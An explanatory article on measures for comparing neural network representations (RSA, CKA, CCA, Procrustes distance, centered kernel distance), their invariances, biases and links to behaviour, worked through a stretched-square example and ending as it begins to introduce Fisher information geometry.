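# Information geometry for comparing representations across neural networks

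## How are the representations of two networks usually compared?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which are the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good enough, without requiring particular activations in between, so two networks can perform the same task with quite different activations. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience compare activations to learn whether two networks, or a network and a brain, solve a task in the same way.

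Most comparisons of two networks' representations treat each network's activations for a set of inputs as a cloud of points and score how similar the two clouds are in shape. Information geometry, a branch of mathematics that treats probability distributions as points in a curved space, instead assigns a length to a small change based on how far it moves a distribution. The case for using this alternative depends on what the point-cloud measures already do well.

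### From layers to activation matrices

A layer takes one list of numbers and returns another, with one entry per unit (or neuron). The returned list is the input's activation vector at that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023; published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2025), describes the usual set-up. A researcher feeds the same inputs to both networks, picks a layer in each, and stacks each layer's activation vectors as the rows of a matrix. This activation matrix has one row per input and one column per unit, and is what the field calls the representation of those inputs. A similarity measure turns two such matrices into one number.

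A very small example is enough to show how the main measures work. Take four inputs at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). Network A copies them. Network B stretches the first axis threefold and leaves the second alone. Their activation matrices, X for A and Y for B, are

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\\-3&1\\-3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every column here averages to zero. Most measures need this, and with real data the researcher first subtracts each column's mean.

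In general, two representations cannot be compared by subtracting one matrix from the other entry by entry. The rows correspond, because both networks received the same inputs, but the columns do not, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that shuffling a network's units changes nothing of substance but gives a large entry-by-entry difference. Neuroscientists met the same obstacle earlier. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but had no way of saying which unit of a model corresponded to which recorded cell or patch of a brain scan. Reordering the units is not always enough, because a feature that one network holds in a single unit can be spread over many units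 in another, in which case no one-to-one matching exists.

### Behaviour and representation

It is easier to compare two networks' outputs than their internal representations. If two classifiers both use the same output column for the probability of "cat", and likewise for every other class, we can count the inputs on which their answers differ. Klabunde and colleagues call this functional similarity, distinguish it from representational similarity, and warn against using measures designed for one on the other. For example, a measure that ignores column order is appropriate for hidden units, but on outputs it would give a perfect score to two classifiers that assign full probability to different classes.

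If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the gap. But two networks can behave identically and still have different representations. For example, network B's first unit might always be three times as active as network A's, while their second units match. If the next layer computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ in A and uses the weights $w_1/3$ and $w_2$ in B, the outputs agree on every possible input, although A's representation is a square and B's is a long rectangle. Agreement on a test set is even weaker evidence of similar representations, since the test inputs may be easy ones on which any competent network would agree.

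### Invariance

An invariance of a measure is a change to a representation that leaves the measure's value the same. Reordering the units should clearly be one. The main dispute over the measures is how many other changes should be invariances, and the candidates form a hierarchy. Orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) include all reorderings and preserve every distance and angle between activation vectors. Isotropic scaling multiplies all activations by one positive number. Invertible linear maps include both, as well as unequal stretches and shears, so they don't generally preserve distances or angles. Adding a constant shift to an invertible linear map gives an affine map.

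Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for invariance to every invertible linear map, because the next layer could undo the map by adjusting its weights, as network B's next layer does above. On this view, A and B have the same representation, since an invertible linear map turns one into the other. This relation is called linear equivalence.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this invariance is too broad. They proved that a measure with this invariance gives the same value for any two representations whose rank equals the number of inputs, which can easily happen when a layer has more units than there are inputs. The stretched square is close to that limit. With four inputs and three units in general position, such a measure would report a perfect match between any two networks once their activations are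 centred. They also observed that training depends on scale, because gradient descent fits the directions of large variance first, and that networks with different random starting weights end up with similar directions of large variance. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to two networks that match only in these directions as to two that match only in directions of small variance. They therefore recommended invariance only to rotation and isotropic scaling.

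That recommendation rests partly on facts about training and partly on a judgement about what ought to count as the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead counts two representations as similar when, given either one, the other adds no information about the input, so that $I(\text{input};Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(\text{input};Z_1\mid Z_2)=0$. Any invertible transformation, however complicated, satisfies this condition. Kornblith and colleagues had rejected mutual information as a measure for that reason. In a fully invertible network, every layer holds all the information about the input, so mutual information could not be used to distinguish them.

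### Four measures on the stretched square

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** avoids matching units by comparing inputs with inputs inside each network. The researcher first computes a table of distances between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs, one table per network, and then correlates the two tables. Each table records, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, put it, which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises and which it plays down. In the example the squared distances are these:

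| The two inputs differ in | Number of pairs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| second coordinate only | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| first coordinate only | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| both coordinates | 2 | 8 | 40 |

The Pearson correlation between the two lists of six distances is 0.59. RSA can use different distances and different ways of comparing the tables, and these choices affect the result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues filled their tables with Pearson correlations between activation vectors and compared the tables by Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. For the squared distances above, Spearman's correlation is 0.87. The choice of distance also determines which transformations leave the result unchanged. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, for example, but can change correlations taken across units. Neuroscientists still follow the two steps much as they did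 in 2008. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, for instance, uses Spearman's correlation to compare such tables for 24 objects, built from brain scans, scalp electrical recordings and the layers of a network.

**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** starts from inner products instead of distances. The Gram matrix of a representation is the table of inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs, $K=XX^\top$ for network A and $L=YY^\top$ for B. One centres both tables, so that their rows and columns sum to zero, and takes the cosine of the angle between them as if each were one long vector. With centred activations this comes to

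$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the root of the sum of the squared entries. The second form is handy when there are fewer units than inputs. For the square, $Y^\top X$ has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 144 + 16 = 160. The two norms below are 5.66 and 36.22, and CKA is 0.78.

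Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA to the study of neural networks and tested it on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights. Each layer in one copy should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of the older correlation-based measures. But on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every measure did reasonably well, and one of the older ones slightly outperformed linear CKA.

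CKA also has nonlinear versions, in which another kernel (a function that scores the similarity of two activation vectors) replaces the inner product. The usual choice is the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which gives more weight to close neighbours as the bandwidth σ shrinks. Kornblith and colleagues found that RBF CKA mostly agreed with linear CKA, though its accuracy in the layer test fell to 80.6% when σ was a fifth of the median distance. With σ equal to the median distance, RBF CKA on the stretched square is 0.78, the same as linear CKA to two decimals.

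**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** is a classical statistical method, and the one that Raghu's group had adapted for networks. It looks for a weighted sum of the units of each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\,Yv).$$

CCA then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. For the square, A's first unit correlates perfectly with B's first unit, and A's second with B's second. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and so is the score, as expected because CCA is invariant to every affine map. One variant, singular vector CCA, first discards directions of small variance, on the assumption that they are mostly noise, and so loses part of this invariance.

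**Procrustes distance** returns to the direct comparison of activation matrices, but only after the best rotation or reflection Q of one onto the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*}.$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. No rotation brings the rectangle closer to the square than it already is, so the distance is just the size of Y − X, which is 4. Doubling both representations would double that figure. To remove the dependence on scale, one divides each matrix by its norm and reports the cosine

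$$\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}=\frac{12+4}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{40}}=0.89,$$

or the corresponding angle, about 27 degrees. Williams and colleagues place both in a wider family that they call shape metrics, after the statistical study of shapes in biology. Replacing the rotations by reorderings gives a stricter member of the family, which demands that units match one to one. If one first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, the result is a relative of CCA. They also caution that the looser measures need more inputs before their values settle, because a flexible alignment can fit accidents of a small sample.

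### Why the scores differ

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | any affine map | 1 |
| Procrustes cosine | rotation, isotropic scaling, shift | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, isotropic scaling, shift | 0.78 |
| RSA (Pearson correlation of squared distances) | rotation, isotropic scaling, shift | 0.59 |

Invariance explains why CCA differs from the other three measures, but those three have the same invariances and still disagree. The remaining difference comes from how heavily each formula weights directions of large spread. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the measures in terms of each cloud's principal directions. CCA weights every direction equally, whereas CKA weights each in proportion to its variance. In the example, the two clouds have the same principal directions, so the scores depend only on the weights. Network A always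 has the weights (1, 1). Network B has the weights (1, 1) under CCA, (3, 1) under Procrustes, which uses the spread itself, and (9, 1) under CKA, which uses its square. The cosines between A's weights and B's are 1, 0.89 and 0.78, which match the scores in the table.

All of these numbers are computed correctly, and which one is right depends on how much a threefold stretch should matter. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can have a low linear CKA even when they agree exactly in a weaker sense that allows features to differ in scale and duplication. Such agreement guarantees a CKA of 1 only once those differences are removed.

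On real data, the measures often give similar rankings even when their values differ. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) scored every region of the cortex by RSA with Pearson's correlation. Switching to Spearman's correlation gave region scores that correlated with the originals at 0.99, and switching to CKA gave scores that correlated at 0.91. CKA systematically raised the scores of one high-level visual area and lowered those of early visual cortex, which the researchers attributed to the weight CKA gives to a few dominant directions.

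### When RSA and CKA coincide

RSA grew up in neuroscience and CKA in machine learning, and for some years the two communities treated them as separate methods. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they are nearly the same. A squared Euclidean distance is a combination of inner products:

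$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

The squared Euclidean distance between two representations is the sum of their squared norms minus twice their inner product. In the distance table, one squared norm is constant along each row and the other along each column, so centring the rows and columns removes both and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. Both networks share the factor of −2, so it doesn't affect the cosine between their tables. RSA therefore equals linear CKA exactly if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the distance tables by row and column, and compares them by cosine.

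The stretched square confirms this. The plain cosine between the two distance tables is 0.91, and after centring it is 0.78, the value of CKA. Every row of these particular tables has the same mean, so centring only subtracts a constant, as Pearson's correlation also does. The Pearson score is lower, at 0.59, only because RSA by custom leaves out the diagonal of the table, where each input has distance zero from itself, and CKA keeps it. The diagonal is a quarter of the entries with four inputs but a tenth of a percent with a thousand, although in Gram matrices of high-dimensional data it can still contribute a good deal to the score.

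*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) extends the result to nonlinear kernels. CKA with an RBF kernel is equivalent to a centred form of RSA in which large distances level off. The equivalence does not cover Spearman's correlation, which is widely used in neuroscience but hard to analyse mathematically. Williams also gives a reason to centre. With three inputs and two units, the uncentred cosine is always at least one third, so a researcher could mistake a positive score for evidence of similarity. Williams makes no general recommendation about centring and leaves its merits to further research.

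### What a score implies about decodable information

Geometry is of interest mainly for what it suggests about function, and the link needs an argument. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, supply one for linear readouts, meaning weighted sums of the units such as a next layer might compute. Pick a target z, one desired number per input. For each network, find the weights w that make the readout Xw line up with the target as well as possible, minus a penalty for the cost of the readout:

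$$\max_w\ \tfrac1M z^\top Xw-\tfrac12 w^\top Gw,\qquad G=aC_X+bI.$$

Here M is the number of inputs and $C_X$ is the covariance matrix of the units. The constant a penalises the activity of the readout, and b penalises the size of the weights. The inner product of the two networks' best readouts measures the networks' agreement about this target. Averaged over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated, and then normalised, this inner product equals linear CKA when only the weights are penalised (a = 0) and the mean squared canonical correlation when only the readout's activity is penalised (b = 0).

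The disagreement over invariance thus becomes a question of which penalty to place on the readout. Suppose the target is the first coordinate of the square. If weights are penalized, the best readout from network B is nine times as strong as the one from A, because B's units are three times as active and the best weights on them are three times as large. For the second coordinate, the two readouts are identical. The CKA of 0.78 averages over these cases. If only activity is penalized, the readouts from A and B agree for every target, and the score is 1. Both networks hold the same linearly decodable information, but a later layer could extract the first coordinate from B with smaller weights.

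A CKA of 0.78 therefore does not mean that the networks share 78% of their information. The score also does not reflect targets that a linear readout cannot recover, such as whether the two coordinates of a point on the square have the same sign. Neither network allows any linear readout of this target, so it neither raises nor lowers the score. CKA also averages over random targets, whereas the tasks a network faces are far from random. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing the targets in advance when a researcher has particular tasks in mind, and they note that their results cover linear regression but not yet linear classifiers.

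For Procrustes distance, they prove bounds rather than an identity. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts. The converse holds only when the two Gram matrices differ in few dimensions. If they differ in many, the readouts can be close on average even though the shapes are far apart, so Procrustes distance is in this sense the stricter measure. On the stretched square, with each Gram matrix scaled to have trace 1, the mean squared difference between readouts is 0.32. The bounds allow a squared Procrustes distance between 0.17 and 0.80, and the actual value is 0.21.

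### Which measures are true distances

A mathematical distance is zero exactly when two things are equivalent, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going straight. Procrustes distance and its angular version meet all three conditions when representations that differ only by a rotation count as equivalent. For the angular version, representations that also differ in scale count as equivalent. Regression scores are not symmetric, because predicting A from B is not the same as predicting B from A. RSA, CKA and CCA scores are symmetric, but the dissimilarities obtained by subtracting them from 1 violate the triangle inequality.

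A third network that stretches the first axis of the square one and a half times is enough to violate the triangle inequality. By 1 − CKA, it lies 0.07 from A and 0.05 from B, but A and B lie 0.22 apart. Williams and colleagues looked for such violations in real data. Among 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, 17 were involved in at least one violation with a dissimilarity based on CCA, and 14 with RSA. In a large collection of image networks, the CCA-based dissimilarity failed for about 10% of the pairs they sampled. These violations hardly matter when comparing two or three networks, but they matter when clustering hundreds, because clustering methods assume that two networks close to a third are close to each other. On the brain data, the faulty dissimilarity and the corrected one produced different cluster trees.

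Williams and colleagues fix this by taking the arccosine of the average canonical correlation, which turns the score into an angle, and angles satisfy the triangle inequality. The same step works for CKA, which is also a cosine. On the square, the third network is then 21 degrees from A and 18 from B, while A and B are 39 degrees apart, so the path through the third network is no shorter than the direct one.

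### The present range of measures

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most measures into two groups: those that learn an explicit mapping between the units of two networks, such as CCA and Procrustes distance, and those that compare tables of pairwise similarities or dissimilarities between inputs, such as RSA and CKA. Procrustes distance belongs to both groups because it equals the Bures distance, a quantity from quantum information theory, between the networks' Gram matrices.

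The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists more than thirty measures, many of which fall outside this scheme. Some count the nearest neighbours an input shares across the two representations, without capturing the large-scale layout. Others compare topological features, such as the number of holes in the cloud, or single statistics, such as its intrinsic dimension (the number of variables needed to describe it). One treats Gram matrices as points in a curved space and measures the distance between them there.

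A few measures dominate in practice. In *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) review comparisons among large models of images, language and speech. They describe CKA as one of the most widely used measures, and recommend CCA for closely related spaces and neighbour-based measures where local structure matters.

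## When do CKA and RSA mislead?

CKA and RSA have three main faults. Their scores are biased when a researcher samples too few inputs or units, can be low for networks that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, and often correspond weakly with behaviour. Some of these faults come from describing a representation by straight-line distances and inner products, which a curved geometry would replace. Others would affect any measure. Most of the evidence concerns CKA, but much of it also applies to RSA with squared Euclidean distances, which is nearly the same measure as CKA.

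### Too few inputs or units

A score computed from a sample of inputs and units estimates the true score, which would be computed from all possible inputs and all units. The estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true score.

The usual formula for CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs. If two layers of 1,000 units respond to every input with independent random noise, their true CKA is 0, but the formula gives about 0.5 with 1,000 inputs. This happens because the diagonal of each Gram matrix holds the inner product of every activation vector with itself. These entries are large whatever the layers compute, so the two matrices look similar. With 10,000 inputs, the diagonal is a smaller part of each matrix, and the score falls to about 0.09. It rises again if the layers are wider.

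One remedy is to leave out the diagonal. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used an estimator of this kind, which sets the diagonal entries to zero, and it has since become common in both machine learning and neuroscience. But it corrects only for the sampling of inputs. A neuroscientist also samples units, because electrodes reach a small fraction of the cells in a brain region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the corrected estimator is then too low. The numerator of CKA compares the units of one system with those of the other. The two norms in the denominator compare each system's units with themselves, and these self-comparisons inflate the denominator. When the units of the two systems are independent samples, the average estimate is approximately

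$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_A-1}{N_A}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_B-1}{N_B}\right)}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here N is the number of sampled units and the λs are the eigenvalues of the full system's centred Gram matrix. The quantity γ is an effective number of dimensions. It is 2 for the square of network A, which spreads equally in two directions, and 1.22 for the stretched square of network B. If two systems share a 300-dimensional code perfectly and a researcher samples 200 units from each, the formula gives 0.40 instead of 1, and using more inputs does not correct this.

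Chun and colleagues therefore also leave out every term that pairs a unit with itself. In their simulations, this brings the estimate close to the true value even with small samples of units, although a slight bias remains because CKA is a ratio. The problem is milder for artificial networks, since researchers can usually record the whole layer. For these networks, the number of inputs matters most, and more for some kernels than for others. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable across repeated samples of 10,000 ImageNet images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel still varied slightly more than that with 30,000.

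### A distance without bias

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, remove the bias by changing the measure. Divide each centred Gram matrix by its number of units, and call the results $\bar K$ and $\bar L$. Write $\langle\bar K,\bar L\rangle$ for the product of corresponding entries, averaged over all pairs of inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle\bar K,\bar L\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle\bar K,\bar K\rangle\langle\bar L,\bar L\rangle}},\qquad \mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle\bar K,\bar K\rangle+\langle\bar L,\bar L\rangle-2\langle\bar K,\bar L\rangle.$$

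CKD, the centered kernel distance, uses the same three averages as CKA. For the square and the stretched square, these are 0.5 for A with itself, 20.5 for B with itself and 2.5 for A with B, so CKA is 0.78, as before, and CKD is 4. Each average has an unbiased estimate, which leaves out every term that pairs an input or a unit with itself. Sums and differences of unbiased estimates are also unbiased, but ratios generally are not. Xiong and colleagues prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator.

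They also bound the random error that remains. With M inputs, and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ units drawn at random from the two systems,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}{}^2\big)<C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}.$$

The constant C depends on how extreme the activations can be. Because the first term contains CKD² itself, the bound is tighter for systems that are more alike. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space, whereas the number of inputs needed to estimate a single unit's response across the whole space grows exponentially with that dimension. Simulations with random networks fitted the bound for inputs of 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions. In trained image networks, the variance followed a similar pattern for familiar and unfamiliar images.

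In practice, the number of inputs should be close to the number of units. With 10,000 inputs and 100 units per system, ε is 0.0201. Using ten times as many inputs would reduce it only to 0.0200, whereas doubling the number of units would halve it. Xiong and colleagues tested this on six sets of recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys and on four trained networks. Samples with similar numbers of inputs and units ranked the distances among these systems about as accurately as samples with either ten times as many inputs or ten times as many units, and sometimes more accurately.

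Brain recordings raise a further difficulty because a cell's response to the same image varies between showings. If this noise is independent across cells, one showing per image is enough for an unbiased estimate. If the noise is correlated across cells, the estimate can be too high or too low, and adding images or cells does not help. Showing each image twice helps if the estimator never multiplies responses from the same showing.

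One drawback of CKD is that it depends on scale. Doubling the activations of both networks raises the CKD between the square and the stretched square from 4 to 16, although the two shapes are as similar as before. Kornblith's group designed CKA to avoid this. Xiong and colleagues do not present CKD as a better measure in general, and they recommend using several measures together.

### Differences that do not affect the task

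Even with unlimited data, CKA can be low for two networks that do a task equally well in nearly the same way. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Each input x is a direction, represented as a point on a circle. Four units each respond to directions within 90 degrees of a preferred direction $w_i$:

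$$h_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x),\qquad w_i=(\cos\theta_i,\sin\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i=90^\circ(i-1)+\varphi.$$

The four preferred directions are spaced a quarter turn apart, and the angle φ rotates them together. For any φ, the next layer can recover x exactly by multiplying each unit's activation by its preferred direction and adding the results. Units 1 and 3 prefer opposite directions, so at most one of them is active, and together they contribute the part of x along their shared axis. Units 2 and 4 contribute the part along the perpendicular axis, and the two parts add up to x.

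Now compare the code with φ = 0 to the code with φ = 45°, using east, north, west and south as inputs. In the first code, each input activates a single unit. In the second, each input activates two units equally, and neighbouring inputs share one of them. The Gram matrices have these entries:

| Pair of inputs | φ = 0 | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| an input with itself | 1 | 1 |
| a quarter turn apart | 0 | 1/2 |
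| opposite | 0 | 0 |

After centring, the inner product of the two tables is 2, and their squared norms are 3 and 2. CKA is therefore 2/√6, or about 0.82, even though both codes reproduce every input perfectly.

Whether 0.82 is misleading depends on the task. In the first code, a linear readout can separate north and south from east and west, since every input has its own unit. In the second code it cannot, because the activation vectors for north and south have the same sum as those for east and west. CKA averages over all targets, including this one, so it reflects a real difference in what a linear readout can recover. But this target treats some directions as special, and for tasks that treat all directions alike, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that rotating the code and its readout together leaves the average error unchanged. They call the dependence on φ a confound, meaning something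 a researcher must take into account, and do not claim that it is always a flaw.

The effect is smaller in larger populations. With equally broad tuning and n units, where n is a multiple of four, changing φ changes the normalised inner product of neighbouring inputs by at most (2/n)tan(π/n). This bound is 0.5 for four units and about 0.02 for sixteen. Narrower tuning makes the effect larger again, and training can too. In some simulations, the preferred directions of 15 units converged to just four directions, and in others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

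The effect also appeared in networks that learned their own code. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, on rotated copies of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks were in their equivalent of φ, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91). The networks' error in reproducing the images had no clear relation to φ (a correlation of 0.03).

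### Moving a few points

An older result concerns changes that are less natural but have a much larger effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a representation, moved a group of its points together in one direction, and compared the result with the original. As the distance grows, linear CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the moved points}\|^2}{\text{mean squared length of all points}}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma},$$

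where ρ is the share of points that move, the lengths and means refer to the original centred representation, and γ is its effective number of dimensions. Moving one corner of network A's square far enough lowers its CKA with the original square from 1 to 0.47, even though the other three corners stay in place. With 10,000 points and 100 effective dimensions, moving one point of typical length can lower CKA to about 0.001. A later layer need not be affected, because its weights can be perpendicular to the direction of the move.

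Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network that classifies small photographs. They moved all the points of one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both the original and the altered sets of points with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single point had the same effect, but it had to move much farther.

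They then trained a network to keep its outputs while matching a chosen table of CKA scores between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after training that raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after training that lowered it. They also made the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree. Training raised the scores partly by moving a group of points from one class away from the rest, much as in the theorem, although the objective specified only the scores.

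This shows that a CKA score does not determine behaviour, but it does not show that ordinary training often produces such cases. Davari and colleagues say that some of the transformations may not arise in many applications. They advise the most caution with models whose training is unknown, such as those downloaded from public collections.

One option is to use a measure with different invariances. In an artificial test with two clusters, an RBF kernel with a narrow bandwidth was unaffected because it depends mainly on distances within each cluster. But Davari and colleagues found it much less informative in general. Another option is to use only the order of the distances, as Spearman's correlation does. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can have the same order of all distances between inputs, and therefore the same nearest neighbours for every input, but still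 fail a test based on CKA. This can happen because CKA also depends on how much larger one distance is than another.

Adding invariances has a limit, as Kornblith and colleagues showed for measures that ignore every invertible linear map.

### How well do the scores track behaviour?

The constructed examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed a more systematic test of whether a measure responds to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) and stays nearly constant under changes that do not (specificity).

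They first tested sensitivity on BERT, a family of Transformer language models, by deleting the directions of smallest variance from the last layer's activations, a few at a time. They recorded when the change in each measure's score exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT with different random starting weights. They also tracked the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to judge whether a film review is positive. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. CKA reached the threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the correlations that matter most for a layer's activations, reached it at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

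The same variant of CCA failed the specificity test. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT than between the seventh layer of one copy and any other layer of that copy.

Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a benchmark. For each set of representations, they took the one with the best performance as a reference. They correlated every other representation's distance from it with the difference in performance. The language results included these rank correlations (Spearman's), where higher is better:

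| What varies | Performance on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting weights and layer | probe on question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| starting weights and deleted directions | probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| random seed of the final training stage | unfamiliar sentence types | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| random seeds of both training stages | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
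| random seeds of both training stages | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent. CKA's weakness with deleted directions fits the heavy weight it gives to high-variance directions. Every measure does poorly in the last two rows, perhaps partly because the models there differed less in performance than those in the third row. Ding and colleagues did not expect correlations near 1 in any row, because each kind of performance captures only one way representations can differ.

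A later and much broader comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), covers 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (data in the form of linked nodes). Two of its six tests check whether similarity scores follow differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. The other four use networks whose similarity the researchers controlled. In one of these, the researchers trained some networks on data with an artificial feature that gave away the correct label, more reliably for some groups of networks than for others. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to networks in the same group than to networks from different groups. Of the remaining three tests, one varies the share of random labels in the training data, another varies how much the researchers altered the training examples, and the third compares nearby layers with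 distant ones.

No measure was best overall. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two representations, ranked first for images. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, and RSA did not stand out.

In the test with the artificial feature, CKA separated the groups of an image network perfectly, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.38 on BERT, where neighbour-based measures scored 0.64. Preprocessing also affected scores. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale the activations scored 0.49 and 0.86 at separating BERT models by their share of random labels.

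The assumptions behind *ReSi*'s tests can fail, so its results do not settle which measure is right. *ReSi* could control the training data but not what each network learned from it, and it used the last hidden layer in every test except the one that compares layers. Still, the lack of a consistent winner is good reason to choose a measure for the particular question and to report more than one.

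### Which faults could a curved geometry cure?

A curved geometry would not remove sampling error, because any summary of how a network processes a range of inputs depends on which inputs the researcher used. CKD avoids bias because its formula adds and subtracts averages where CKA divides them, a difference unrelated to curvature.

By contrast, the dependence on φ comes from comparing flat layouts, at least in the four-unit example. As the input moves around the circle, its activation vector traces a closed curve. Two units are active at almost every point, with activations equal to the cosine and sine of one angle, so small turns of equal size always move the activation vector by the same amount. The path along the curve from east to north therefore has length π/2, or 1.57, for every φ. The straight-line distance between the same two points is 1.41 when φ = 0 and 1.00 when φ = 45°. Under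 a measure based on lengths along the curve, the two codes would be identical.

This works so neatly because the code changes at the same rate all the way around the circle. If it changed faster near some directions, rotating it would move the regions of faster change, and the researcher would have to align the two circles before comparing them. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth suggest that a pullback metric, which measures a small change in the input by the size of the change it causes later in the network, could help with symmetries of this kind, but they note that such methods require complete knowledge of the input distribution.

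Displacing a cluster of points would lengthen any path that joins it to the other points if one measures each step within the layer itself. If one instead measures each step by its effect on the output, a displacement that leaves the output unchanged adds no length.

Measuring steps at the output would also tie a score more closely to behaviour, but a measure that follows behaviour perfectly, whether flat or curved, cannot detect internal differences between networks whose outputs agree. A curved measure of hidden layers might still capture differences that CKA and RSA miss, such as the difference between networks that learn new features and networks that largely keep their initial ones. *ReSi* does not test this, since none of its 24 measures uses a pullback metric or Fisher information, the quantity from which information geometry builds its distances.

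## How does Fisher information give a network a geometry?

To measure lengths along a curve, or to measure a step by its effect on the output, we need a rule for the size of a small step. In information geometry, the size of a step depends on how much it changes a probability distribution. Many networks output such a distribution. An image classifier gives a probability for each class, and a language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

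### From KL divergence to Fisher information

The usual measure of how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p over the same outcomes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

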